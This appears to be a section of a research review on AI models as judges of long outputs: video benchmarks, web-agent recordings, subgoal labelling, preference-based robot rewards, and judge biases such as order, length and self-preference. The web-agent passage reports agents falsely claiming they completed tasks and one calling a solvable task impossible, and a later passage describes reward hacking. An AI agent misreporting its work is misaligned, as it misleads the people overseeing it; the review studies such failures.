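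In this version, the search uses only the question. If two answers disagree about the colour of a coat that the question doesn't mention, the program doesn't look specifically for the frames that show it. The judge also gives only one verdict on everything it receives, so no other verdict can make up for a missing chunk.

### Short answers about 100 hours of video

*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested this arrangement on 457 YouTube videos in seven subject areas, such as history, drama and podcasts, with about 100 hours of video in each. Gemini-3-Flash wrote each question from two related stretches of video, each 10 to 30 minutes long. Answering the question had to require both stretches, and the question had to describe people and objects by their surroundings instead of naming them.

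Gemini also wrote a correct answer and four worse versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour, gesture or on-screen label. Any two of the five answers form a pair, and the one with milder or no errors counts as better. The benchmark has 630 pairs. The answers average about 240 words, so the benchmark tests judges on long evidence rather than long outputs.

Seventeen judges compared the two answers in one prompt and had to pick one. They received 128 frames, either retrieved from the 64 best-matching chunks, two per chunk, or evenly spaced over the subject area's 100 hours. The table shows the accuracy of nine judges. The other eight, all small open models, scored between 44.3% and 56.7% with the retrieved frames.

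| Judge | Retrieved frames | Evenly spaced frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Flash | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

People chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time on a sample of 152 pairs, and the majority vote of the three people who saw each pair was right on 96.7%. But their task was much easier, because a model had already picked out the relevant moments from the two correct stretches of video and the display highlighted the differences between the answers. The judges had no such help, so the gap of nearly 18 points reflects the difficulty of both finding the evidence and assessing it.

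The selection of pairs also lowers the judges' scores. Islam and Song kept a pair only if at least one of two weak judges got it wrong. A model similar to those judges may prefer the same wrong answers, which can push its score below 50%. Gemma-4-E4B scored 44.3% on 630 pairs, where the sampling error is only about four points, so it did worse than guessing.

### How much the size of the collection matters

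Islam and Song gave three of the judges smaller collections built around the same evidence. With retrieval, accuracy fell as the collection grew from the two relevant stretches, about an hour in total, to the full 100 hours. It dropped from 73.6% to 67.5% for Qwen-3.7-Flash, from 63.9% to 59.5% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and from 62.9% to 59.7% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. With evenly spaced frames instead, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 49.2%. Retrieval therefore prevented most of Gemma's decline and raised its accuracy on the full collection by 10.5 points, the largest gain for any judge.

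A loss of three to six points is modest for a hundredfold increase in video. These judges were already wrong on 26% to 37% of pairs when given only the relevant hour. Their 128 frames covered that hour at one every 28 seconds, so they could easily miss a label that appears for a few seconds. The sweep did not include the strongest judges, which may lose more or less than these three.

The best retrieval model ranked both relevant stretches in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions, and at least one of them for 79.0%. Each subject area has about 290 stretches, so ten random picks would include both about once in a thousand tries. The retrieval figures only roughly indicate how often the judge received the evidence it needed, because they measure the ranking of long stretches, while the judge gets frames from short chunks.

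To find out why the four strongest judges failed, Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that those judges got wrong. In about 61% of them, retrieval had missed the deciding evidence. In 15%, it found the right chunk, but neither of the two frames showed the deciding moment. In 16%, the judge had the evidence but reasoned badly, and in 6% it misread the frame. The remaining 2% probably had wrong labels.

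Islam and Song conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the evidence. Consistent with this, sharper images changed Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and raising its reasoning effort from low to high added only half a point. But the inspection covered only wrong verdicts. Retrieval rarely found both stretches, so it may have missed the evidence almost as often when the judges were right. If so, the 61% is weak evidence about what caused the errors.

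### Clues in the answers themselves

The scores with evenly spaced frames are surprisingly high. At one frame every 47 minutes, the judge sees on average one or two frames from the hour that contains the evidence, and these will almost never show the deciding moment. Gemini-3.7-Flash still chose the better answer 71.0% of the time, probably by using clues in the wording of the answers.

Islam and Song tried to remove such clues by having two models rank all five answers without the video and rejecting the set if both got the order exactly right. This test is lenient because guessing gives the right order only once in 120 tries, and a model that can often tell which of two answers is better will still usually make a mistake when ranking five.

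Length is one remaining clue to which answer is better. The longer answer is better in only 41.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter one could be right up to 58.3% of the time. The judges also scored only two to seven points lower with the transcript but no frames, although the errors are supposed to be visible only in the frames. Running each judge with no video at all would show how much of the 75.4% comes from the wording.

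Swapping the order of the two answers separates strong judges from weak ones more clearly than accuracy does. Qwen-3.8-Max changed its verdict after a swap 14.8% of the time, and Gemini-3.7-Flash 21.6%. The rates for Gemma-4-26B-A4B (49.1%) and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite (47.5%) were close to random guessing. When a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders, Qwen-3.8-Max leads with 67.8%, followed by Gemini-3.7-Flash with 65.2%, while Gemma falls to 35.1%.

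### Judges trained on short clips

The VideoJudge models, which scored near 50% on these pairs, come from a project on much shorter videos. In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 25,000 instructions about videos, each with a good response. One model wrote worse responses meant to deserve ratings from 1 to 4, and another rated them. If a rating didn't match the intended one, the first model revised the response using the second model's comments. The researchers used the resulting 104,000 or so rated responses to train judges with three and seven billion parameters.

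Two reviewers checked 250 pairs of responses rated 2 and 3, where the two models had disagreed most. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.8% of the pairs, and each matched the intended preference more than 92% of the time, so the labels seem sound even for close cases.

Waheed and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter judge beat general models of 32 and 72 billion parameters on three of four benchmarks. However, they built two of their rating test sets with the same method as the training data, which gives their judges an advantage on those sets. They also found that text-only judges given a detailed description of the video did worse than judges given frames, so a written description is a poor replacement for the frames.

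VideoJudge was trained on at most 60 frames per video. Islam and Song infer from its low scores on their benchmark that training on short clips doesn't prepare a judge to find evidence in a large collection. That may be true, but they didn't test Qwen2.5-VL, the model VideoJudge builds on. That model might have scored just as low, since most models of its size did.

In both benchmarks, the judge compares or rates text about a video. When a model generates the video, the video itself is the long output, and the judge has to assess qualities such as whether a character looks the same throughout. A good score on questions about existing videos doesn't show that a judge can do this.

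### Recordings of web agents

A recording of an agent at work contains a series of images, as a video does, along with the agent's actions and its stated reasons for them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 recordings of four models doing tasks on websites, such as shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules. Six experts judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. When two experts labelled the same recording, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

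Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges. Most received the agent's reasoning and actions but only the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text version of the page's structure. The table compares some of these judges with the fixed rules that web benchmarks normally use to decide whether an agent succeeded. Precision is the share of recordings marked as successful that experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of truly successful recordings that the method marked as successful.

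| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3, summary of changes at every step | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

The judges passed too many failures, and the rules rejected too many successes. In one task, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rules rejected the answer because they required an exact match with the name alone.

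The two rows for Llama 3.3 compare a judge that got the final page with one that got a model's summaries of how the page changed at each step. The summaries cover more of the recording, but the judge that used them had much lower precision. That judge also used a different prompt and counted a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 as success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the recording.

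Such errors don't affect all agents equally. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the GPT-4o judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and Llama 3.3 by only five.

| Agent | Success rate, experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

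Lù and colleagues criticise the rules for ranking Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o when the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. On these tasks the judge also wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, although by a small margin.

Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one task, a user asked to see the product in the second row and second column, and the agent opened one from the first row but reported that it was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this. In another task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

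The judge also missed details of the instructions. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another task, an agent found a travel time but reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer, and the judge passed that too.

An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests how much these judges rely on the agent's account. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% without any view of the page. It was close to useless for detecting side effects, since more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. All these judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

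### Labelling every step against subgoals

A single verdict on success doesn't distinguish an agent that failed at the start from one that failed just before the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. Each subgoal depends on the ones before it. For example, to give a presentation a closing slide, an agent must open the file, add a slide at the end, change its title and save the result.

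The recordings average 55 steps. For each step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible on that computer, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Annotating a task took 5 to 20 hours. A reviewer independently labelled the same recording, and the two agreed with kappas of 0.99 on the subgoal, 0.85 on feasibility, 0.87 on progress and 0.94 on completion.

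Wang and colleagues first tried giving the judge a separate prompt for every combination of step and subgoal, but an average task would need about 500 calls just to identify the subgoals. They then used one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted, so the calls had to run one after another. In the final version, the judge gets all the screenshots, actions and reasoning in one prompt and labels every step. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such large requests.

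Wang and colleagues justify keeping a recording whole mainly on practical grounds, citing the number of calls and the delay. The judge still gives many small verdicts, so the final design resembles the translation method in which a judge reads a whole document but assesses one sentence at a time.

The table shows how well the judges matched the human labels, measured by macro-F1. This is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

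| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6% | 94.3% | 93.3% |

Both judges did well on the subgoal and on completion, but the completion scores somewhat overstate their accuracy because Wang and colleagues counted a label only if the judge had answered the preceding questions about that step correctly. The last row therefore leaves out many of the steps that confused the judge.

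The weakest result is on feasibility. People labelled the subgoal as infeasible at 15.3% of steps, while Sol did so at 5.1% with maximum reasoning and 9.7% with none. A judge that called every subgoal feasible would get a macro-F1 of about 46%, so 61.9% is not a large improvement. Wang and colleagues note that feasibility is often unclear from a recording. For example, an option may seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu. Progress can be just as ambiguous, such as when an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug.

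It was much easier to judge whether each subgoal was complete by the end of the recording. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, the human reviewer 95.6%, and Luna 91.2%. Luna cost about $15 for the whole benchmark, compared with $250 for Sol.

Even at 94.1%, Sol can misjudge many whole tasks. If its errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly only 58% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would raise that share. The benchmark's main score counts a task only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so one wrong "no" from the judge fails the task. The best five agents score between 74.8% and 77.7% on this measure, too close to rank with confidence.

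These results look far better than those for the web agents, but the judges here are also more than a year newer, get a screenshot of every step, and answer specific questions instead of giving one overall verdict. Giving the same judge both kinds of question about the same recordings would show how much the subgoals help.

### From preferences between segments to a reward

Researchers also use judges to teach robots. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, but a formula for that reward is hard to write by hand. Researchers can instead show a judge two short segments of the agent's attempts, ask which one does the task better, and learn a reward from many such preferences.

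The judge says nothing about individual steps, so the method needs a link between its verdict and the reward of each step. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula. Let r(s, a) be the estimated reward for taking action a in situation s, and let R be the sum of these rewards over a segment:

R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_k, a_k)

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

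Suppose the three steps of segment A have estimated rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which total 1.6, and those of segment B total 1.0. The formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%, that the judge will prefer A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual verdict. The loss is 0.44 if the judge prefers A and 1.04 if it prefers B. Training reduces the loss by raising the estimated rewards in the preferred segment and lowering those in the other.

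One verdict constrains only the difference between two sums, so it doesn't show which of A's three steps made A better. The reward model has to learn that from other comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

### One frame, three frames or a rating

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) had a vision-language model compare two single images of an agent's surroundings and trained a reward model on the answers. The method discarded pairs that the vision-language model marked as unsure.

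In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a Gemini judge the first, middle and last frame of each of two segments. The judge first describes and compares the segments, then gives its preference in a second step. In preliminary tests, the researchers found three frames a good compromise, because a single frame showed too little of the behaviour and 30 frames made the queries much slower. Their method, PLARE, does not use a reward model. It replaces the summed reward with the log-probabilities that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives to the actions in each segment. Training then makes the actions in preferred segments more likely.

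One study checked a vision-language judge's labels against correct ones on 10,000 comparisons for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks. Although the tasks were simple and the segments short, the judge was right on only about 70% of the comparisons for opening a drawer, opening a safe door and sweeping an object into a hole, and on 81% for sliding a plate. It called 35.5% of the plate comparisons ties, compared with 3% for the drawer.

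After training, the robot succeeded 70.0% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% with RL-VLM-F and 78.3% with correct labels. Luu and colleagues trained both methods on the same labels, so the gain over RL-VLM-F comes from how each method used them and doesn't show that three frames are better than one.

ERL-VLM, another method from the same group, has the judge rate single segments instead of comparing them. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that sees one image for simple tasks and several for complicated ones, then chooses from a short scale of labels such as "bad", "ok" and "good". Luu and colleagues prefer ratings partly because the prompts are shorter and the judge invents fewer differences between equal outputs. Both reasons also apply to text judges.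 They add that a single comparison gives little information.

Ratings need a different link to the reward. The method scales a segment's summed reward R to between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the labels. If label i covers the range from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, its probability is proportional to

exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the label whose range contains R gets the highest probability.

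Ratings have a problem similar to the bunched scores of text judges. Early in training, almost every attempt fails, so nearly all the labels are "bad". A reward model can then fit them by predicting "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues reduce this problem by including examples of every label in each training batch and giving the rare labels more weight. They report better results than earlier methods that used vision-language models for rewards.

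### Whether to compare segments or whole trajectories

Comparing short segments gives more precise feedback than comparing whole attempts. If two attempts have 500 steps each, comparing them whole yields one verdict about 1,000 steps. Cutting each attempt into ten segments can yield ten verdicts about 100 steps each, which makes it easier to work out which actions deserve the reward. Short segments are also easier to judge from a few frames, since three frames may describe two seconds of movement fairly well but would miss most of a long attempt.

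The judge may not assess a segment by the reward collected within it, even though the formula assumes it does. Suppose the true reward is how far a robot pulls a drawer open. In segment A, the robot grips the handle firmly, but the drawer doesn't move. In segment B, it nudges the drawer open by a centimetre and then loses its grip. B contains more reward, but a sensible judge might prefer A because the robot is about to succeed. Training would then assign a high reward to gripping the handle, and the robot might learn to grip it repeatedly without pulling.

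Comparing whole attempts avoids this error because the recording includes the result of the grip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used whole trajectories for a similar reason, to reduce the harm from a wrong model of how people form preferences. Its method also needed less information from each verdict, because it started with a human-written reward and used preferences only to learn corrections to it.

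However, their experiments can't settle the argument, because a program generated the preferences from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the assumption about summed rewards was true by construction. Testing that assumption would require real verdicts from people or vision-language models on both segments and whole attempts.

A compromise would be to show the judge the whole attempt but ask about only one segment. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* found that scores for single actions were more useful for training when the judge could see the later steps. But a judge that knows how an attempt ended is more likely to favour a segment for what it led to, and the Bradley-Terry formula would still attribute that preference to the steps inside the segment.

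## Systematic biases, random variation and panels of judges

A judge may pick the wrong report because it has a consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as a report's length or its place in the prompt. Its verdict may also vary randomly from run to run. Repeating a comparison, or adding up verdicts on many segments, can cancel out random errors. But a judge that favours long reports will favour them in every run and every segment, and other judges may share its preference.

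### Order bias

Chen and colleagues measured order bias on the two tasks in LongJudgeBench that use direct comparison. Each judge received every pair in both orders with the plain prompt. The table shows order inconsistency, the share of pairs on which a judge picked the same position both times. The last column contains estimates based on the published figures.

| Judge | Inconsistency, medical reviews | Inconsistency, creative writing | Accuracy, creative writing | Accuracy on consistent creative pairs |
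|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3% | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.1% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.3% | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 37.8% | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.9% | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9% | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

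The published accuracy is an average over the two orders. When a judge picks the same position twice, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. If we ignore ties and failed verdicts, then

accuracy = inconsistent share × 0.5 + consistent share × accuracy on consistent pairs

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives (0.511 − 0.787 × 0.5) / 0.213, or about 55%. Kimi-K2.6 almost always chose the same text in both orders, but its choice matched the annotators' only about 57% of the time. Removing order bias therefore doesn't by itself make a judge accurate.

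For some judges, though, a consistent verdict is more likely to be right than an average one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text twice. A developer could keep those verdicts and send the other 62% of pairs to people. The 72% figure is based on only about 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points.

A judge that guessed at random would pick the same position twice on half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% is far above that, so it must strongly prefer one position. Lower rates are harder to interpret, because a judge whose choices vary randomly between two similar texts will also sometimes pick the same position twice. Counting each position separately can distinguish the two causes, since a judge with only random variation will pick the first position twice about as often as the second. *AudioJudge* (2025), a test of models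 that judge speech, reports both counts.

Qwen3-32B was less consistent on both tasks when it used extended reasoning. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, stops either system from gaining an unfair advantage, but it leaves GPT-4o-mini without a verdict on nearly four in five creative pairs. The best judges in Islam and Song's video test reversed their verdicts much less often than the weaker ones, so choosing a different judge may help more than averaging over orders.

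### Length and the content that takes up space

A longer report often deserves to win because it covers more. Length bias is a preference for longer outputs beyond what their content justifies. To measure it, researchers have tried several ways of separating the effect of length from that of content.

The best-known correction dates from 2024 and belongs to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chat models' answers with those of a baseline model. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the correction as removing the length term from a regression that predicts the judge's preferences. In simplified form, the regression is

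P(judge prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b × d)))

Here q is the difference in quality between the two systems, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and b is the strength of the length effect. Fitting the formula to many verdicts gives estimates of q and b. The length-controlled win rate is the formula's prediction when d is zero. If q is 0.2 and system X's extra length adds 0.6, the formula predicts that X wins 69% of the time, but only 55% at equal length. The correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

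But the regression can't show why longer answers win. If report X is longer because it includes a chapter on tax that the user needed, the correction removes the credit for that chapter along with any credit for padding. Another 2024 analysis, summarised in the same paper, found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Judges of research reports should reward coverage, so a correction designed for chat replies could be too strong for reports. The correction is also unreliable if one system always writes much longer reports, because few pairs would then be close enough in length to show what happens when d is near zero.

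Comparing an answer with a longer rewrite of it gives a cleaner test of length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 such pairs, in which the longer version elaborated on the answer without adding facts. On a measure where zero means no preference and positive scores favour the longer version, a Llama judge scored +0.44, and two judges labelled Pro and Flash scored +0.40 and +0.24. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version.

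The study also cut content from answers and found that the judges preferred the complete versions 88% to 100% of the time. It presents this as evidence that they recognise completeness. That seems right for Claude, which preferred longer text only when it contained more content. The other three judges may have preferred the complete answers simply because they were longer, so the result is weak evidence that they recognise completeness.

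Some models prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times the original length, then tested whether five reward models could tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The table shows their accuracy when the correct solution was the short one and when it was the long one, before and after a correction the study calls nulling.

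| Reward model | Short one correct | Long one correct | Short one correct, after nulling | Long one correct, after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

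*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference between these two accuracies:

length bias = accuracy when the longer output is better − accuracy when the shorter output is better

By this measure, DeBERTa had a bias of +34 points before the correction, while the three Skywork models and the AllenAI model had biases between −8 and −25 points. A rule that always penalised long answers would make those four worse. Nulling almost eliminated DeBERTa's bias but left its accuracy slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. For the other four models, it reduced the bias and barely lowered accuracy on short solutions.

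The same vision-language study separates length from *informativeness bias*, a preference for the answer that contains more information even if the image contradicts it. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was worse in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% and then 50%, so the judges' accuracy on the original benchmark may have come largely from this bias. Adjusting for length wouldn't necessarily correct it, because a short answer can also contain a lot of wrong detail.

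*AudioJudge* looked only at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. Every judge significantly preferred the longer answer. This hardly affected the ranking of systems, partly because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and partly because no system gained more than the others. If one system always gave longer answers, the same bias would move it up the ranking.

Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the preferences of four judges and found length bias in three, but none in Skywork. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can have different biases, so accuracy alone isn't enough for choosing between them.

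A limited search found no test of this kind on outputs of several thousand tokens. The creative texts in LongJudgeBench are roughly matched for length, so they are of little use for such a test. The surveys would suit it better. Those from AutoSurvey, one of the automatic systems, average about 47,000 tokens, twice the length of the human-written ones. A judge with a strong preference for length would rank AutoSurvey's surveys above the human-written ones more often than the experts did. Chen and colleagues point out that the surveys could be used to study sensitivity to length, but they don't report how often judges ranked AutoSurvey's higher.

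### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Family preference* is the tendency to favour outputs from related models, as when a GPT judge favours another version of GPT. Either would make a leaderboard unfair if the judge or a related model were also competing.

A judge may score its own outputs higher than those of other models because it favours itself or because its outputs are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that win rates can't distinguish between these explanations when the judge is a strong model.

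*Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of each output. Its measure, called the DBG score, is

DBG = the judge's score for its own outputs − the gold judgment of those outputs

Suppose a judge gives its own reports an average of 8.5 and other models' reports 7.5. If the gold judgments are 8.3 and 7.5, only 0.2 of the one-point gap comes from the judge overrating its own reports. With ratings like these, a judge that overrated every model's reports by 0.2 would get the same DBG score, so we also need to compare its scores for other models with the gold judgments. Gold judgments of long reports are expensive, and experts disagree about them.

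*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses a less obvious problem. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer when it judges that question. It may then choose its own wrong answer because it is confused, and would have chosen the same answer from anyone. The paper compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability:

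self-preference = average over questions of (preference for its own wrong answer − preference for the other model's wrong answer)

If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 37% of the time, self-preference accounts for only three percentage points. The other 37 come from the judge's inability to tell which answer is right. Krumdick and colleagues found the same problem in judges that couldn't answer the finance questions they were judging. Switching to another company's judge won't help much if it is equally unable to tell, but including an expert's answer in the prompt probably will.

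*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate selections that they and the others had made. The raw scores showed a self-preference. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, no positive self-preference remained, and the judges rated their own selections lower on originality.

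A second analysis, which kept all ten judges, also found no significant self-preference on average. But the effect varied considerably between judges, so a particular judge could still favour its own outputs. The study's title refers to another effect, in which telling a judge whose output it is rating changes the score. Removing names from the prompt is a simple way to prevent this.

Family preference may be harder to avoid. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found such a preference, including some that adjusted for quality. In its own experiment, no judge scored its own outputs. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family. One proposed explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. If so, hiding the author's name isn't enough, because the style remains. None of these findings establishes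 how large the effect is on research reports or stories, where a judge reads thousands of words in a familiar style.

### How much verdicts vary from run to run

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tests random variation in detail. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, such as coding, writing and ethics. They also scored each answer 50 times. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

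The study measures the *flip rate*, the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (number of trials with the most common verdict ÷ all trials)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but most of the variation came from about half of the tasks. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate for any one judge on a single task was 56%. The rate could exceed 50% because judges could also choose a tie.

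The researcher then drew smaller samples of trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and 11 trials 95%. These are averages over all tasks. For the 15 less stable tasks, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. (The abstract makes this look easier, because it gives 15 trials as the requirement for 95%.)

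Simple probability explains the wide range. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a majority of three trials matches that verdict 97% of the time. To reach 95%, a majority vote needs nine trials if the judge gives its usual verdict 75% of the time, and about 65 if it does so 60% of the time. This supports the paper's recommendation to run a few trials on every pair and then repeat only the close ones. Doing so matters more for long outputs because each trial uses more tokens. Eleven comparisons of two 10,000-token reports, with 1,000 tokens of instructions each time, use about 231,000 input tokens, five and a half times as many as comparing the reports once in each order.

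Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word instead of sampling, reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One task still had a flip rate of 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. Order bias is another possible cause. According to the method description, the order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so a judge that always picked the first answer would flip about half the time.

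The paper's evidence of order bias is weak for a related reason. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which the paper interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A. If the order varied at random, the result suggests that GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers. If A always came first, we can't tell whether it preferred its own answers or the first position. The paper acknowledges that self-preference may have contributed.

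The wording of the prompt also affected the verdicts. On ten of the tasks, the judges received a second prompt that asked for the same thing in different words. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

The scores also varied when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two single scores therefore has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, while the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A judge would have to score each answer about 31 times to measure a gap to within 0.3 points.

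All these figures come from two small models by one provider, and from pairs chosen to be close. Flip rates may be lower where one output is clearly better, and may differ for other models. Repeating a comparison more times only shows more reliably which verdict a judge usually gives, and on long creative texts Kimi-K2.6's usual verdict was wrong about 43% of the time.

### Weighting the members of a panel

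Using several different judges can cancel the biases of individual models as well as random errors. The simplest panel takes a majority vote or averages the judges' preferences, which gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. *Who can we trust?* proposes BT-sigma, a method that estimates each judge's reliability from the judges' comparisons, without human labels.

The method extends the Bradley-Terry formula, which robotics researchers use to turn preferences into rewards. Each output i has an unknown quality sᵢ, and each judge k has an unknown noise level σₖ:

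P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ))

Suppose output i is better than output j by one unit. A sharp judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer i with a probability of 88%, while a noisy judge with a σ of 2 should do so with a probability of only 62%. BT-sigma works in three steps:

1. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities to reduce order bias.
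2. An optimisation program searches for the qualities and noise levels that best fit all the judges' probabilities together.
3. The outputs are ranked by their estimated quality. In the fit, a judge with a high σ has less influence on that ranking.

A judge that often contradicts itself by preferring outputs in a cycle gets a high σ.

The researchers tested a panel of eight open models, each with three to nine billion parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking and people's ratings, averaged over four qualities, including coherence and fluency.

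| Method | News summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges weighted equally | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| BT-sigma | 0.50 | 0.60 |

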